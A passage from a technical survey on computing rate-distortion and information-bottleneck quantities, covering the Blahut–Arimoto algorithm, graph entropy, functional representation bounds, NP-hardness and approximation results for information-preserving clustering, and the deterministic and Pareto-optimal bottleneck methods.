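### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently discovered the standard algorithm in 1972, and Imre Csiszár later proved that it converges, according to *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026). It replaces the limit on the loss with a price λ per unit of loss and minimises

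$$F=\sum_{x,t}p(x)\,p(t|x)\left[\log_2\frac{p(t|x)}{q(t)}+\lambda\,d(x,t)\right]$$

over both the encoder p(t|x) and an auxiliary distribution q(t) on the answers. For a given encoder, the best q is the actual distribution of its answers, and F then equals I(X;T) plus λ times the average loss. The algorithm starts with a q that gives every answer a positive probability, and alternates between two updates:

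$$p(t|x)\leftarrow\frac{q(t)\,2^{-\lambda d(x,t)}}{\sum_{t'}q(t')\,2^{-\lambda d(x,t')}},\qquad q(t)\leftarrow\sum_x p(x)\,p(t|x).$$

Each update minimises F over one of the two distributions while the other stays fixed, so F never rises. For each input, the algorithm assigns each answer a probability proportional to the answer's current overall probability, with a penalty for loss. It then recalculates the overall probabilities.

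In the three-input example the loss must be zero, so λ is infinite and the factor $2^{-\lambda d}$ is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest. Suppose q(a) starts at 0.8. Input 2 then gets answer a with probability 0.8, and the new q(a) is 1/3 + 0.8/3 = 0.6. The next values are 0.533 and 0.511. The optimum is 0.5, and each step divides the distance to it by three.

Convergence can be slower in general, but there is a simple guarantee. Let q* be the optimal distribution of answers and let KL(q*‖q), the sum of q* log₂(q*/q), measure how far q is from it. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) gives a short proof, inspired by Csiszár's, that after step k the value of F exceeds the minimum by at most KL(q*‖q_{k−1}) − KL(q*‖q_k). Over K steps these differences add up to at most KL(q*‖q₀). Since F never rises, the last excess is no larger than the average one, so

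$$F_K-F_{\min}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_0)}{K}.$$

If all N answers start with equal probability, the numerator is at most log₂ N. With 1,000 answers, about 1,000 steps are enough for an error of 0.01 bits. If there are also 1,000 inputs, the calculation goes through about a billion table entries, which takes a computer seconds. The same proof provides a stopping rule. If no answer's probability grew by more than a factor of $2^\delta$ in the latest step, F is within δ bits of its minimum.

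Near the optimum, convergence is often much faster than 1/K. He, Saunderson and Fawzi (2023), in *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms*, showed that these algorithms are a form of gradient descent that measures distance by relative entropy (the KL above) instead of ordinary length. The 1/K rate holds in general, but the error shrinks by a constant factor per step if the objective is curved enough. Wang (2026), in *Relaxation Kernel, Spectral Dissipation, and Global Convergence of Blahut–Arimoto Dynamics*, showed that if the optimum uses every answer, each step close to it multiplies KL(q*‖q) by at most (1 − g)², where g is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the optimal encoder. For the three inputs, g is 2/3, so the factor is 1/9, which matches the threefold shrinkage of the distance.

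A user usually has a loss limit D in mind, not a multiplier λ. The original algorithm must try different values of λ until the loss equals D, and it becomes unstable if R(D) has a straight segment, where one λ corresponds to many loss limits. *Bregman divergence based em algorithm* (Hayashi, 2022) solves the problem directly for a given D. *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does so by adjusting λ within every step, which made the computation up to ten times faster in its experiments. For M inputs and N answers, this method gets within ε of R(D) in roughly MN log N/ε operations.

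These methods approximate the minimum. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (Huffmann and Boche, 2025) proves that R(D) is computable but that no algorithm can produce an exactly optimal encoder for every computable input. The proof uses two "don't know" answers with losses d₁ and d₂. The optimal encoder uses only the one with the smaller loss, so it changes abruptly when d₁ passes d₂. An algorithm that reads the two losses digit by digit may never determine which is smaller. But if they are that close, either choice is nearly optimal, and if the input is a table of exact fractions, an algorithm can compare the losses directly.

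### Too many answers, or answers without a fixed meaning

Every Blahut–Arimoto update goes through the whole list of possible answers. In graph colouring, where the encoder must separate certain pairs of inputs, any independent set of vertices is a possible answer, and there can be exponentially many. In the random version, the encoder assigns each vertex X a random independent set W that contains it. The lowest possible value of I(X;W) is the graph entropy H(G), which János Körner introduced in 1973. This is the limit for long blocks mentioned in the previous section.

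For n equally likely vertices, Cardinal and colleagues write it as

$$H(G)=\min\;\frac1n\sum_v\log_2\frac1{p_v},$$

where p_v is the probability that a random independent set contains v, and the minimum is over all distributions on independent sets. This is a convex function of only n numbers. The hard part is to tell which lists of n numbers are possible. An independent set contains at most one vertex of any clique (a group of vertices that are all joined to one another), so the values of p_v in a clique add up to at most 1. These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. In the five-vertex ring from the previous section the largest cliques are single edges, so the conditions allow every p_v to be 1/2, which would give an entropy of 1 bit instead of the true 1.32. But an independent set in this ring has at most two vertices, so the average p_v is at most 2/5.

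A graph is perfect if the number of colours it needs equals the size of its largest clique, and the same holds for every graph left after deleting some of its vertices. For perfect graphs the clique conditions are sufficient, as *An Efficient Algorithm for Partial Order Production* (2008) explains, and a polynomial-time algorithm by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver finds their largest independent sets. Combined with general convex optimisation methods, this algorithm can compute their graph entropy to any accuracy in polynomial time. The entropies of a perfect graph on n vertices and its complement add up to exactly log₂ n. The five-vertex ring is not perfect. Its complement is another five-vertex ring, and the two entropies add up to 2.64 bits, more than log₂ 5, which is about 2.32. According to *Complementary Graph Entropy, AND Product, and Disjoint Union of Graphs* (2023), a graph is perfect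 exactly when neither it nor its complement contains a chordless ring of odd length five or more.

*Poset Entropy versus Number of Linear Extensions* (2014) notes that no complete list of linear conditions is known for general graphs. Graph entropy is as hard to approximate as chromatic entropy, because the two extreme kinds of graph in the previous section's hardness result differ just as much in graph entropy. Graph entropy is never more than chromatic entropy, so it stays low when few colours are enough. If no independent set has more than n^ε vertices, seeing W leaves at most ε log₂ n bits of uncertainty about X, so the graph entropy is at least (1 − ε) log₂ n. A convex problem can therefore be NP-hard when its list of answers is given only implicitly.

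Convexity also requires a loss d(x,t) that does not depend on the encoder. In the information bottleneck, what an answer t predicts about Y depends on which inputs receive it, so the loss changes with the encoder. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) describes an alternating algorithm with an extra update that recalculates what each answer predicts about Y. The algorithm never increases the objective, but it may not reach the global minimum.

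### What it costs to remove the randomness

A random encoder becomes a deterministic function if its coin flips count as a second input. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, bounded the cost of doing this. Their lemma states that for any X and T with finite I(X;T) there is a random variable Z, independent of X, such that T is a function of X and Z and

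$$H(T|Z)\le I(X;T)+\log_2\bigl(I(X;T)+1\bigr)+4.$$

Suppose Alice sees X, and she and Bob both have a copy of Z. The average number of bits she must send to tell him T is then H(T|Z), to within 1 bit. H(T|Z) is also the amount of information about X that an observer gets from seeing both Z and T, so the lemma limits the harm done by publishing the random numbers.

In Li and El Gamal's construction for a list of answers, each answer t gets a random number Z_t drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Given the input x, Alice picks the answer with the smallest Z_t/p(t|x), which selects each t with probability exactly p(t|x). Bob cannot calculate these ratios because he does not know x, but both can sort the answers by Z_t/p(t), and Alice sends the position K of her answer in that order. The average of log₂ K is at most I(X;T) + 1.53. The logarithmic term in the lemma arises because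 K has no fixed upper limit, so its code must also indicate how long the number is.

*The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) improved the bound to less than I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 and also less than I + log₂(I + 4) + 0.24, where I is I(X;T). The table uses the smaller of the two.

| I(X;T) | Bound on H(T\|Z), 2017 | Bound on H(T\|Z), 2026 | Excess over I(X;T), 2026 |
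|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 6.0 | 3.6 | 256% |
| 10 bits | 17.5 | 14.0 | 40% |
| 100 bits | 110.7 | 106.9 | 7% |
| 1,000 bits | 1,014.0 | 1,010.2 | 1% |

The formula cannot be improved much. Li and El Gamal gave an example that shows the logarithmic term is necessary. Li proved that for large I the bound approaches I + log₂ I + 0.081, and no bound that depends only on I can have a smaller constant.

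For a particular encoder, a quantity called functional information determines the cost to within 1.44 bits. For each answer t, let f_t(w) be the probability that a random input x has p(t|x)/p(t) ≥ w. Functional information is the average over t of

$$-\int_0^\infty f_t(w)\log_2 f_t(w)\,dw,$$

and *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) contains a simple proof that the cost is never lower. In the three-input example, f_t is 2/3 for w up to 1 and 1/3 from there to 2, so the functional information is 0.918 bits. A shared coin achieves exactly this.

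Under the strict demand, the lemma also limits how much more a deterministic encoder needs to reveal than a random one. Fixing Z at any value z gives a deterministic encoder whose answers are all acceptable. H(T|Z) is the average entropy of these encoders' answers, so at least one encoder has entropy no greater than H(T|Z). The best deterministic encoder therefore reveals less than log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits more than the best random one, where I is now the minimum for random encoders. If the demand only limits the average loss, the encoder for a single z might exceed that limit, but Li and El Gamal showed that choosing randomly between two values of z is enough and adds at most 1 bit. For perfect graphs, Cardinal and colleagues report that the gap between chromatic entropy and graph entropy is at most log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, and that this bound is essentially tight.

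The gap per input shrinks if the encoder handles many inputs together. For 1,000 independent copies of the three-input problem, Li's bound for repeated use gives H(T|Z) ≤ 671.3 bits. So there is a deterministic function of all 1,000 inputs that gives each an acceptable answer and reveals at most 0.671 bits per input, compared with 0.918 when a deterministic encoder treats them separately. The construction is impractical because it needs a random number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of answers.

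## How hard is it to group inputs while losing little predictive information?

When accuracy means keeping information about a target Y, how much is lost by putting an input into a group depends on what else is in the group. Suppose X is a word from a news article and Y is the article's topic. Grouping "referee" with "striker" and "offside" loses little information about the topic, but grouping it with "inflation" loses much more.

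The simplest version of the problem limits the number of groups. A deterministic encoder must divide n inputs into at most k groups and keep I(Y;T) as large as possible. Let d be the number of values that Y can take. Each input x comes with a forecast of the target, the distribution p(y|x), and a group's forecast p(y|t) is the weighted average of its members' forecasts. The grouping loses

$$I(X;Y)-I(Y;T)=H(Y|T)-H(Y|X)=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t_x)\bigr)$$

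bits of information about Y, where t_x is the group of x and KL is the relative entropy from the previous section. A good grouping puts inputs with similar forecasts together.

### When deterministic groups are optimal

*Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (Geiger and Amjad, 2016) proves that no random encoder with k possible outputs preserves more information about Y than the best deterministic one. For a fixed joint distribution of X and Y, I(Y;T) is a convex function of the encoder. The encoders with k possible outputs form a region whose corners are the deterministic encoders, and a convex function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner.

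The same argument works if the objective includes a penalty on entropy, as in maximising I(Y;T) − βH(T), because −H(T) is also convex. It also works for co-clustering, where one encoder groups the values of X and another groups those of Y. It fails if a single encoder must group both variables, as when X and Y are successive states of the same process. Geiger and Amjad found a table with three states in which the best deterministic division into two groups keeps 0.0288 bits and a randomised one keeps 0.0316. The argument also fails if the objective penalises I(X;T), as in the information bottleneck, because it is then a difference of two convex functions.

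### Exact optimisation is hard even for two groups

If the target is the input itself, then I(Y;T) = H(T). Two groups then keep a full bit exactly when each has probability 1/2, so the reduction from Partition in the first section applies. In *Information-Distilling Quantizers*, Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues (2018) state the two-group case as a subset sum problem, which is to choose inputs whose total probability is as large as possible without exceeding 1/2.

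In *Optimal Mutual Information Quantization is NP-complete*, Mumey and Gedeon (2003) use the same kind of reduction for every fixed k ≥ 2. The problem is to decide whether some grouping keeps at least a given number of bits about Y, and they set Y = X and the threshold to log₂ k bits. This reduction proves that the problem is NP-hard. They prove the same for co-clustering, where the groups of X and Y must match one to one to reach log₂ k bits. Membership in NP is easy to check for the threshold log₂ k, but not for thresholds that require comparing sums of logarithms.

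The case Y = X is strongly NP-hard, but *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* (Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within 0.0861 bits of the largest H(T) possible with k groups. The guarantee comes from an upper limit on the entropy, calculated by keeping the largest probabilities as they are and spreading the rest evenly over the remaining groups, as if one could split inputs between groups. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and three groups, this gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The best real grouping has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.485 bits.

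For practical purposes, then, the case Y = X is nearly solved. A general target is harder to approximate.

### Why some targets resist approximation

Cicalese and Laber (2018), in *Information theoretical clustering is hard to approximate*, proved that minimising H(Y|T) with k groups is APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, there is a constant η > 0 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an H(Y|T) of at most 1 + η times the minimum. The result holds even if all inputs are equally likely.

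The reduction starts from vertex cover, where the chosen points must touch every link of a network. Each link becomes an input, and Y is one of its two endpoints, picked by a fair coin. A link on its own leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. Grouping two links leaves 1.5 bits if they share an endpoint, because Y is then the shared point half the time, and 2 bits if they don't. Good groups therefore tend to be stars, sets of links that all meet at one point. A star with p links leaves 1 + ½ log₂ p bits.

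The construction would fail if the network contained a triangle. A triangle's three links have only three endpoints, so they leave log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, less than the 1.79 bits of a three-link star, even though no single point touches all three links. Cicalese and Laber therefore use networks without triangles in which no point has more than three links. In such a network, no group of p links leaves fewer bits than a star of p links.

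If k points cover all the links, one can assign each link to a chosen endpoint and get k stars. For the networks in the proof, Cicalese and Laber show how to do this so that every star has two or three links. With E links in total, the result is

$$H(Y|T)=\frac{3k}{E}+\frac32\left(1-\frac{2k}{E}\right)\log_2 3 .$$

If every cover needs at least (1 + ε)k points, the k groups cannot all be stars, because the centres of k stars would form a cover of only k points. The groups that are not stars then raise H(Y|T) above this value by at least a constant factor. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so approximating H(Y|T) accurately enough is NP-hard too.

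A ratio guarantee on H(Y|T) is weaker than the same guarantee on lost information, because H(Y|T) includes H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains without any grouping. Suppose H(Y|X) is 1 bit and the best grouping loses 0.01 bits. A grouping whose H(Y|T) is within 10% of the minimum could have an H(Y|T) of 1.111 bits, which means it loses about eleven times as much information as necessary. Conversely, a grouping whose loss is within 10% of the minimum always has an H(Y|T) within 10% of the minimum. A proof that H(Y|T) is hard to approximate within some ratio therefore also shows that the loss is hard to approximate within that ratio.

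Cicalese and Laber state their theorem as a ratio, but an additive version follows from their numbers. In the instances with a small cover, H(Y|T) is between 1.5 and 1.79 bits, so a gap of a factor 1 + η is at least 1.5η bits. H(Y) is the same for every grouping of an instance, so the gap in I(Y;T) is just as large. Hence, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a grouping within c bits of the best I(Y;T) unless P = NP. The constant η is unspecified and may be tiny. In these instances Y has as many values as the network has points, so the derivation does not apply to targets with few values.

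### What approximation algorithms guarantee

The known algorithms also divide into those that approximate lost information and those that approximate H(Y|T). Cicalese and Laber report three results on lost information. Chaudhuri and McGregor gave an algorithm in 2008 that comes within a factor O(log n) of the smallest loss when all inputs are equally likely. Ackermann and colleagues gave one that comes within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε > 0, but it requires every forecast to give each target value at least some constant probability, and its running time is exponential in k/ε. Jegelka and colleagues showed that, under similar assumptions, a version of k-means, the standard method for grouping points in space, comes within a factor O(log k).

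The restriction on forecasts excludes ordinary data such as tables of word counts, where most entries are zero. The relative entropy from a forecast that allows an event to one that excludes it is infinite. *Approximation Algorithms for Clustering via Weighted Impurity Measures* (Cicalese and Laber, 2018) drops the restriction but gives a guarantee only on H(Y|T). Its simplest algorithm groups inputs that have the same most likely value of Y. If Y has more than k values, the algorithm first merges values of Y until k remain.

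A second algorithm achieves a factor O(log² min{k, d}), which does not depend on the number of inputs. It relies on a theorem that some grouping within this factor of the optimum has at most one mixed group, meaning a group whose members have different most likely target values. In an unmixed group, the algorithm can replace Y with the yes-or-no question of whether Y takes its most likely value, which changes the group's contribution to the objective by at most a factor O(log d). It then searches for the groups by dynamic programming, rounding the numbers to keep the running time polynomial.

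This guarantee is useful only if T nearly determines Y. H(Y|T) is at most log₂ d for any grouping, so if the minimum is 1 bit or more, even putting all inputs into one group comes within a factor of log₂ d of the minimum.

Greedy merging has a different sort of guarantee. It starts with every input in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union loses the least information. In machine learning this is the agglomerative information bottleneck, which Slonim and Tishby introduced in 1999. Communications engineers use it to construct polar codes, where the set of possible channel outputs is too large to handle directly. Kartowsky and Tal (2017), in *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law*, proved that it loses at most

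$$O\left(k^{-2/(d-1)}\right)$$

bits for a fixed number d of target values, whatever the number of inputs and their probabilities. For some tables even the best grouping loses this much, apart from a constant factor, so Kartowsky and Tal call the method optimal "in the power-law sense".

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, because each forecast is a point in a space of d − 1 dimensions and the k groups only have to cover that space. For a yes-or-no target, doubling the number of groups divides the bound by four. With 11 target values, halving the bound takes 32 times as many groups, and with 101 values it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many. *An Upgrading Algorithm with Optimal Power Law* (2020) describes a faster variant with the same power law and smaller constants. The variant splits the target into d − 1 yes-or-no questions and applies greedy merging to each, which takes about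 d·n log n steps.

| Algorithm | Quantity | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and McGregor | lost information | factor O(log n) | equally likely inputs |
| Ackermann and colleagues | lost information | factor 1 + ε | no forecast near zero; time exponential in k/ε |
| Most likely target value | H(Y\|T) | factor O(log n + log d) | equally likely inputs |
| Cicalese and Laber, second algorithm | H(Y\|T) | factor O(log² min{k, d}) | none |
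| Greedy merging | lost information | O(k^(−2/(d−1))) bits | fixed d |

A bound on the loss in bits is of little use if X carries only a thousandth of a bit about Y. Bhatt and colleagues studied what fraction of I(X;Y) the best grouping can keep. For a yes-or-no target, a number of groups proportional to log(1/I(X;Y)) is enough to keep any fixed fraction below 1, and some distributions require that many. The proved constants are large, so the theorem needs about 1,040 groups to guarantee keeping half of 0.001 bits. The fraction kept by the best two groups can be arbitrarily small, and grouping inputs by the best guess of Y can keep far less than that.

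Bhatt and colleagues also warn that extra groups may not bring diminishing returns. In one example, Y has four equally likely values, and X is one of the three values Y did not take, picked at random. The best encoders with two, three and four groups keep 0.12, 0.25 and 0.42 bits about Y, so each extra group adds more information than the one before. A user who adds groups until the gain looks small may therefore stop too early.

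### A yes-or-no target is easy

If Y has only two values, an efficient algorithm finds the best k groups exactly. It sorts the inputs by P(Y=1|x) and then considers only the ways to cut the sorted list into k consecutive stretches, because at least one of these is optimal.

To see why, suppose a group forecasts Y = 1 with probability q. An input with probability p loses

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=-h(p)-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

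bits in this group, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The term −h(p) is the same for every group, and the rest is a straight line as a function of p. Draw one such line for each group and move every input to the group whose line is lowest at its p. This cannot increase the total loss, and recalculating the groups' forecasts cannot increase it either. Each of the k lines is lowest on at most one interval, so the new groups are consecutive stretches of the sorted list.

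Twenty inputs can form five groups in about 7.5 × 10¹¹ ways, but a sorted list of twenty has only 3,876 divisions into five stretches. Dynamic programming avoids listing even those. Let L(m, j) be the least contribution to H(Y|T) from the first j inputs when they form m groups. Then

$$L(m,j)=\min_{i<j}\bigl[L(m-1,i)+w_{ij}\,h(\bar p_{ij})\bigr],$$

where w_ij is the total probability of inputs i + 1 to j and p̄_ij is their average value of p. Each entry requires a comparison of fewer than n earlier ones, so the table takes about kn² steps. Bhatt and colleagues report a faster version that needs only about k(n − k).

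With more target values, the groups are separated by flat surfaces instead of straight lines. Burshtein and colleagues proved that some optimal grouping divides the space of forecasts into convex regions, one for each group. For two groups, Cicalese and Laber note that this leads to an exact algorithm with about n^d steps. For k groups, the surfaces separating each pair of groups together determine the assignment, so an exhaustive search over them takes time polynomial in n if d and k are fixed. But with ten groups and ten target values, the exponent is in the hundreds.

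The reductions from Partition and vertex cover use targets whose number of values grows with the size of the instance. Finding the best grouping is easy for any number of groups when Y has two values, but it is hard even for two groups when Y can have any number of values. The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of target values than on the number of groups.

### Limiting entropy instead of the number of groups

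A cap on the number of groups counts a rare group as much as a common one. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, charge for entropy instead and minimise

$$H(T)-\beta\,I(Y;T),$$

where β is the price of a bit about the target.

Their algorithm is an iteration in the style of Blahut and Arimoto. It assigns each input to the group t with the largest value of

$$\log_2 q(t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|t)\bigr),$$

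then recalculates the group probabilities q(t) and forecasts q(y|t), and repeats. The first term favours groups that are already large, and the second favours groups with a similar forecast. Strouse and Schwab derived the rule as the limit of a family of objectives that includes the ordinary information bottleneck. They noted that the limit of the solutions need not solve the limiting problem, and so did not claim optimality for the rule. Geiger and Amjad's convexity argument shows directly that some deterministic encoder is optimal, but not that the iteration finds it.

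The four-input table from the first section shows how the iteration gets stuck. At β = 2, the optimal grouping is {1,2}, {3,4}, with an objective of −0.43. If the iteration starts with all inputs in one group, it stays there with an objective of 0, because an empty group has q(t) = 0 and can't regain members. If it starts with each input in its own group, it stays there with an objective of 0.47, because the groups are equally large and each group's forecast already matches its input's exactly. For any table with equally likely inputs and distinct forecasts, an iteration that starts with each input in its own group stays there at every positive β.

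In Strouse and Schwab's experiments with 256 inputs and 32 target values, the inputs were only approximately equally likely. Their iterative algorithm ran two to five times faster than the one for the ordinary information bottleneck and achieved similar results on the ordinary bottleneck's objective. Researchers usually repeat the run to reduce the risk of a poor local optimum. For example, *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) uses many random starting points and keeps the grouping with the most information about the target.

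For a yes-or-no target, extending the sorting argument avoids the local optima. This extension is derived here and is not a result from Strouse and Schwab. The score in their assignment rule is still a straight line in p for each group, shifted by log₂ q(t), so some optimal grouping again consists of consecutive stretches of the sorted inputs. A dynamic program that counts each stretch's entropy as well as its prediction loss finds the exact optimum in about n² steps, and the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance.

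### A strict limit on entropy

Instead of penalising entropy, one can set a limit R and maximise I(Y;T) among deterministic encoders with H(T) ≤ R. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) points out that allowing at most 2^R groups guarantees H(T) ≤ R. This cap can be much stricter than necessary, because many rare groups together add little entropy.

Under a strict limit, the best deterministic encoder can keep less information about Y than a random one. In the four-input table with a limit of 0.9 bits, the best deterministic encoder keeps 0.311 bits about Y. A random encoder keeps 0.37 bits if it always puts inputs 1 and 2 in one group and input 4 in another, and puts input 3 in the second group with probability 0.264. Its output has an entropy of 0.9 bits, which meets the limit.

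The published hardness proofs do not cover this problem. Mumey and Gedeon's theorem and Cicalese and Laber's both fix the number of groups. Their results do imply hardness when the problem has both an entropy limit and a cap of k groups, because k groups have at most log₂ k bits of entropy, so a limit of log₂ k excludes nothing. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves hardness for random encoders with a limit or a penalty on I(X;T), but its construction relies on a random encoder and does not carry over to deterministic ones.

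However, a reduction from Partition shows that the version without a cap is NP-hard. Given whole numbers that sum to 2B, where B is at least 4, the reduction sets δ = 1/(4B). It creates two large inputs with probability (1 − δ)/2 each and, for each number a, a small input with probability δa/(2B). With Y = X and a limit of 1 bit, the task is to get H(T) as close to 1 as possible without exceeding it.

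1. If the two large inputs share a group, the entropy is well below 1 bit.
2. If they are in different groups and there is no third group, the entropy is at most 1 bit. It is exactly 1 bit only if the small inputs divide into two halves of equal probability.
3. If they are in different groups and there is a third group, the entropy exceeds 1 bit. A third group with probability r adds h(r) − r bits, which is more than δ/(2B). The imbalance between the other two groups can subtract only about δ², or half as much.

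The best encoder therefore reaches exactly 1 bit if and only if the list splits into two parts with equal sums. For the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, the large inputs each have probability 0.475, and any third group raises the entropy to at least 1.038 bits.

This derivation is weaker than the vertex cover result because it relies on very precise probabilities and does not rule out close approximations. It also does not extend to Strouse and Schwab's form with a weight β. If Y = X, their objective is (1 − β)H(T), so the best encoder puts all inputs in one group when β is below 1 and is the identity when β is above 1. For a target with many values, that form has yet to be proved hard.

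### Mapping the whole trade-off

Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, tried to find the best deterministic encoder for every entropy limit at once. These encoders form the Pareto frontier, the set of groupings for which no other grouping has both lower H(T) and higher I(Y;T). An algorithm that combines the two quantities with a fixed weight β can find only the part of the frontier on its convex hull, the outline of a string stretched over the points from above. In the paper's examples, most of the frontier lies below that outline.

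One example groups the 26 letters and the space to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. The most prominent point on the frontier separates the space from everything else, and another separates vowels from most of the consonants. Several good groupings put "q" by itself. The letter is so rare that a separate group adds little entropy, but it is highly informative because "u" nearly always follows it. When the number of groups is capped, "q" is too rare to justify its own group.

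Their algorithm, the Pareto Mapper, starts with each input in its own group and keeps a list of the best groupings found so far, which form the current frontier. For each grouping in its queue, it tries merging every pair of groups. If the resulting grouping is at distance d from the frontier, the algorithm adds it to the queue with probability $e^{-d/\varepsilon}$. If ε is 0, it pursues only groupings that are on the frontier when it finds them. As ε grows, the search approaches a full enumeration.

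Tan and colleagues checked the Pareto Mapper on a reduced alphabet of ten symbols, small enough to test every partition. The true frontier has 94 points. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm found all of them. With ε = 0, it returned 91 groupings, 88 of them on the frontier, and missed six points. The iterative method with trade-off parameter β found nine of the 94 points.

On random tables with 30 target values, the running time at ε = 0 grew roughly as n⁵, so twice as many inputs took about 32 times as long. The number of groupings on the frontier also grew polynomially, which a theorem of Tan and colleagues makes plausible. If N points have independent random coordinates, the expected number on their frontier grows as log N. The logarithm of the number of partitions of n inputs is roughly n log n, so if their coordinates were independent, the frontier would grow at about that rate. The coordinates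 of real groupings, H(T) and I(Y;T), are not independent because they tend to rise together, so the evidence that their frontier grows polynomially is numerical.

This scaling does not conflict with NP-hardness, because NP-hardness concerns the worst table and the experiments used typical random ones. Tan and colleagues describe a worst case in which Y = X and the input probabilities are random. I(Y;T) then always equals H(T), so a grouping that keeps more information also has more entropy, and every partition is on the frontier. Listing that frontier for twenty inputs would take 5.2 × 10¹³ entries. The fast setting also does not guarantee finding the optimum, as the six missed points show, and a heuristic that sometimes misses the best grouping can run in polynomial time without implying P = NP. For any fixed ε above zero, Tan and colleagues expect the running time to become exponential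 once n is large enough.

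## Is the information bottleneck itself hard to compute?

The hardness proofs in the previous section concern deterministic encoders with a fixed number of groups. In October 2026 Bruno and Vaccaro proved that the information bottleneck is NP-hard even when the encoder may be random, although allowing random answers made the error-free problem easy. But their proof rules out only very accurate approximations, and the problem is much easier when the target has few possible values.

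### Two forms of the problem

In its constrained form, the problem is to find

$$\mathrm{IB}(R)=\max_{p(t|x)} I(Y;T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;T)\le R.$$

The information bottleneck reverses the problem from the first section by setting a maximum on what T reveals about X instead of a minimum on what it keeps about Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner studied the same problem in 1975, long before it had its present name.

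The Lagrangian form replaces the ceiling with a price β for each bit revealed about X:

$$L_\beta=\max_{p(t|x)}\bigl[I(Y;T)-\beta\,I(X;T)\bigr].$$

(Tishby, Pereira and Bialek put the weight on bits about Y instead of bits about X, so their β is the reciprocal of the weight used here.) Only weights between 0 and 1 are interesting. T never carries more bits about Y than about X, so at a weight of 1 or more, an encoder that reveals nothing is optimal.

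The curve IB(R) is concave, because choosing at random between two encoders and including the choice in the output achieves any point on the line segment between their two points. The values of L_β for all β therefore determine the curve. However, a concave curve can still be hard to compute.

The difficulty is easiest to see from the point of view of someone who observes T. Each value t leaves the observer with a distribution Q_t over the possible inputs, called a posterior. For any distribution Q over the inputs, let F(Q) be the entropy that Y would have if X were drawn from Q, minus β times the entropy of Q itself. Then

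$$I(Y;T)-\beta\,I(X;T)=F(P_X)-\sum_t p(t)\,F(Q_t),$$

where P_X is the true distribution of X. An encoder can produce any set of posteriors whose weighted average is P_X, so the task is to split P_X into posteriors with the lowest average F. As *Bottleneck Problems* explains, this amounts to finding the largest convex function that lies nowhere above F, and reading off its height at P_X.

For a binary input, this can be done with a drawing. Suppose X is a fair coin, Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1, and β is 1/2. A posterior is a single number q, the probability that X is heads. F is 0.5 at q = 0.5, falls to 0.441 near q = 0.055 and q = 0.945, and rises again towards both ends. A straight line under the curve touches it at the two low points and is 0.059 below it at q = 0.5. The best encoder therefore reports X with an error rate of 5.5%, and L_β is 0.059 bits.

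A posterior over n inputs has n − 1 free coordinates, so a grid with 100 steps per coordinate has far too many points to search. F is the difference of two concave functions, so it may have many local minima, and no descent method is guaranteed to find the lowest.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a way to make the problem convex. The encoder's possible answers are forecasts of Y, and the loss of answer r for input x is KL(p(y|x)‖r). For a fixed list of forecasts, this is an ordinary rate-distortion problem, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves. As with graph entropy, the difficulty is the length of the list, which has to contain all of the infinitely many possible forecasts.

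### What the algorithms guarantee

Tishby and colleagues avoided the infinite list by adjusting the forecasts during the calculation. Their algorithm starts with some encoder and a limited number of values of T, and repeats three updates:

$$p(t|x)\leftarrow\frac{q(t)\,2^{-\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\|q(y|t))/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad q(t)\leftarrow\sum_x p(x)\,p(t|x),$$

$$q(y|t)\leftarrow\frac{1}{q(t)}\sum_x p(x)\,p(t|x)\,p(y|x),$$

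where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The first two are the Blahut–Arimoto updates, and the third recalculates what each value of T predicts about Y.

As in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, no update raises the objective, so its values converge. Tishby and colleagues warned that this does not make the solution unique, because the objective is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all three together. Like the deterministic iteration in the previous section, this one can get stuck at its starting point. If the starting encoder ignores the input, every value of T gives the same prediction about Y, and the updates change nothing, however the objective weighs compression against prediction.

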